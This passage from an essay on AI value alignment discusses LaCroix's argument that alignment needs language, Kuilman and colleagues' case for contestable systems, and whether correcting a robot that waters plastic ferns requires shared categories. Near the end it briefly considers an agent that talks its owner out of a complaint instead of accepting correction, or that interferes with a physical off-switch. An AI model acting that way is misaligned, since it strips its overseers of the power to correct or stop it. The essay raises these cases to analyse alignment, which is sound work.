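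The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024) that observing people isn't enough and that robust alignment requires communication in language. The argument draws on economists' work on delegation. An employer who knows everything her employee knows can in theory write a contract that makes him do exactly what she would have done, even if he wants something else. But delegation can fail even when both sides want the same thing. If I choose a number and we both win a prize if you guess it, we will probably lose.

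LaCroix concludes that delegation goes wrong because the parties have unequal information, and that conveying complex information requires language, because words can be combined into new sentences as precise as the speaker needs. Parents, for instance, teach their children subtle norms by talking to them. Asking people what they want is also faster than inferring it from what they do, and when the stakes are high there may be no time to collect examples. LaCroix compares fixed objectives to the hand-written rules of early AI, which were too rigid for a changing world. People's values change too, and they can use language to explain how.

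This makes a strong case that language helps, but a difference in categories isn't an ordinary case of unequal information. An employee who hides his lack of skill knows something that his employer doesn't. If the robot's category "healthy" includes plastic ferns, the robot and its owner may both be unaware that their categories differ, so neither has anything to tell the other until a plastic fern turns up. LaCroix accepts that language isn't sufficient for alignment and says that language relies on shared meanings.

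LaCroix also doubts that current language models communicate in the required sense, because they learn the form of language but not its meaning. However, the argument requires only a functional grasp of language, and the doubt looks too strong by that standard. In the experiments with Claude, written advice about other people's dilemmas changed what the model did when it faced dilemmas itself.

In *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) focus more on what happens after people specify a goal wrongly than on how they communicate it. They think such mistakes are bound to happen, because designers can't foresee everything that will be relevant. They retell Dennett's story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers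 then build another robot that considers side effects. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through irrelevant ones, such as whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the walls.

People also disagree about what is relevant, and designers may not have consulted everyone who matters. Most recommendation systems are meant for adults, for example, but children use them too. Kuilman and colleagues therefore want people to be able to contest a system's design and decisions throughout its life, and want objections to lead to changes. Designers can change the context (including the data and features the system takes into account), the goal it optimises, or what is salient to it (which patterns it can pick up).

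It may not be obvious which of these is at fault. Suppose the robot waters the owner's plastic fern. Its training may have included no plastic plants, so its category of healthy plants never had to exclude them. It may be able to tell plastic from leaf, but have earned its points for what the owner saw on her screen. Or its camera may be too poor to show the difference. These are roughly failures of match, significance and counterpart, respectively, and more photographs of plastic ferns would fix only the first.

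Kuilman and colleagues leave the diagnosis to human designers, because an automatic procedure would again have to know in advance what was relevant. They offer no experiment, and the process could be slow. They suggest looking for conflicts during design, when the people involved first disagree about what the system is for, as well as after it has made a mistake.

### Does correction need shared categories?

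Correction requires some agreement about categories, but less than a complete specification does. If the owner points at the plastic fern and says "not this one", she and the robot only have to pick out the same object and agree that watering it was wrong, even if their categories of healthy plants differ widely. She can also cut the robot's power with a switch, which works whether or not they share any categories.

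The correction doesn't specify which other objects it covers. "Not this one" could mean no plastic plants, no plants in the hall, or nothing in a blue pot. If the robot's categories are similar to the owner's, it will probably generalise as she would and leave her plastic orchid alone too. Otherwise she may have to correct it about one object after another. In that sense a correction is another example, with the same weaknesses as the examples in training.

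Somebody also has to notice the mistake. The owner will see a puddle under a plastic fern, but on camera she can't tell a painted leaf from a healthy one. If people look only at injury records, they probably won't contest a fall in recorded injuries. Correction can also come too late. If the robot lets the ferns dry out in the first week, the owner can correct it when she gets home, but the ferns will already be dead.

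A capable agent must also be willing to accept correction, and "let people correct you" is a goal in human categories. The agent needs to know which people count, and that talking the owner out of her complaint doesn't count as accepting correction. Yudkowsky expects an AI's categories to differ most from ours in cases like this. Developers can avoid part of this problem with physical controls that work whatever the agent's categories are, at least while the agent can't interfere with them.

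The robot could make better use of its owner's attention by choosing which questions to ask before she leaves. If it is unsure whether she means "healthy" or "green and leafy", another thousand ordinary ferns won't help, because both categories include them. Asking her about a photograph of one painted rubber plant would show which she means, much as Armstrong and colleagues' pairs of pictures did in CoinRun. This works only if the robot is already considering both categories, and if the owner can see from the photograph, or knows from somewhere else, that the leaves are painted.
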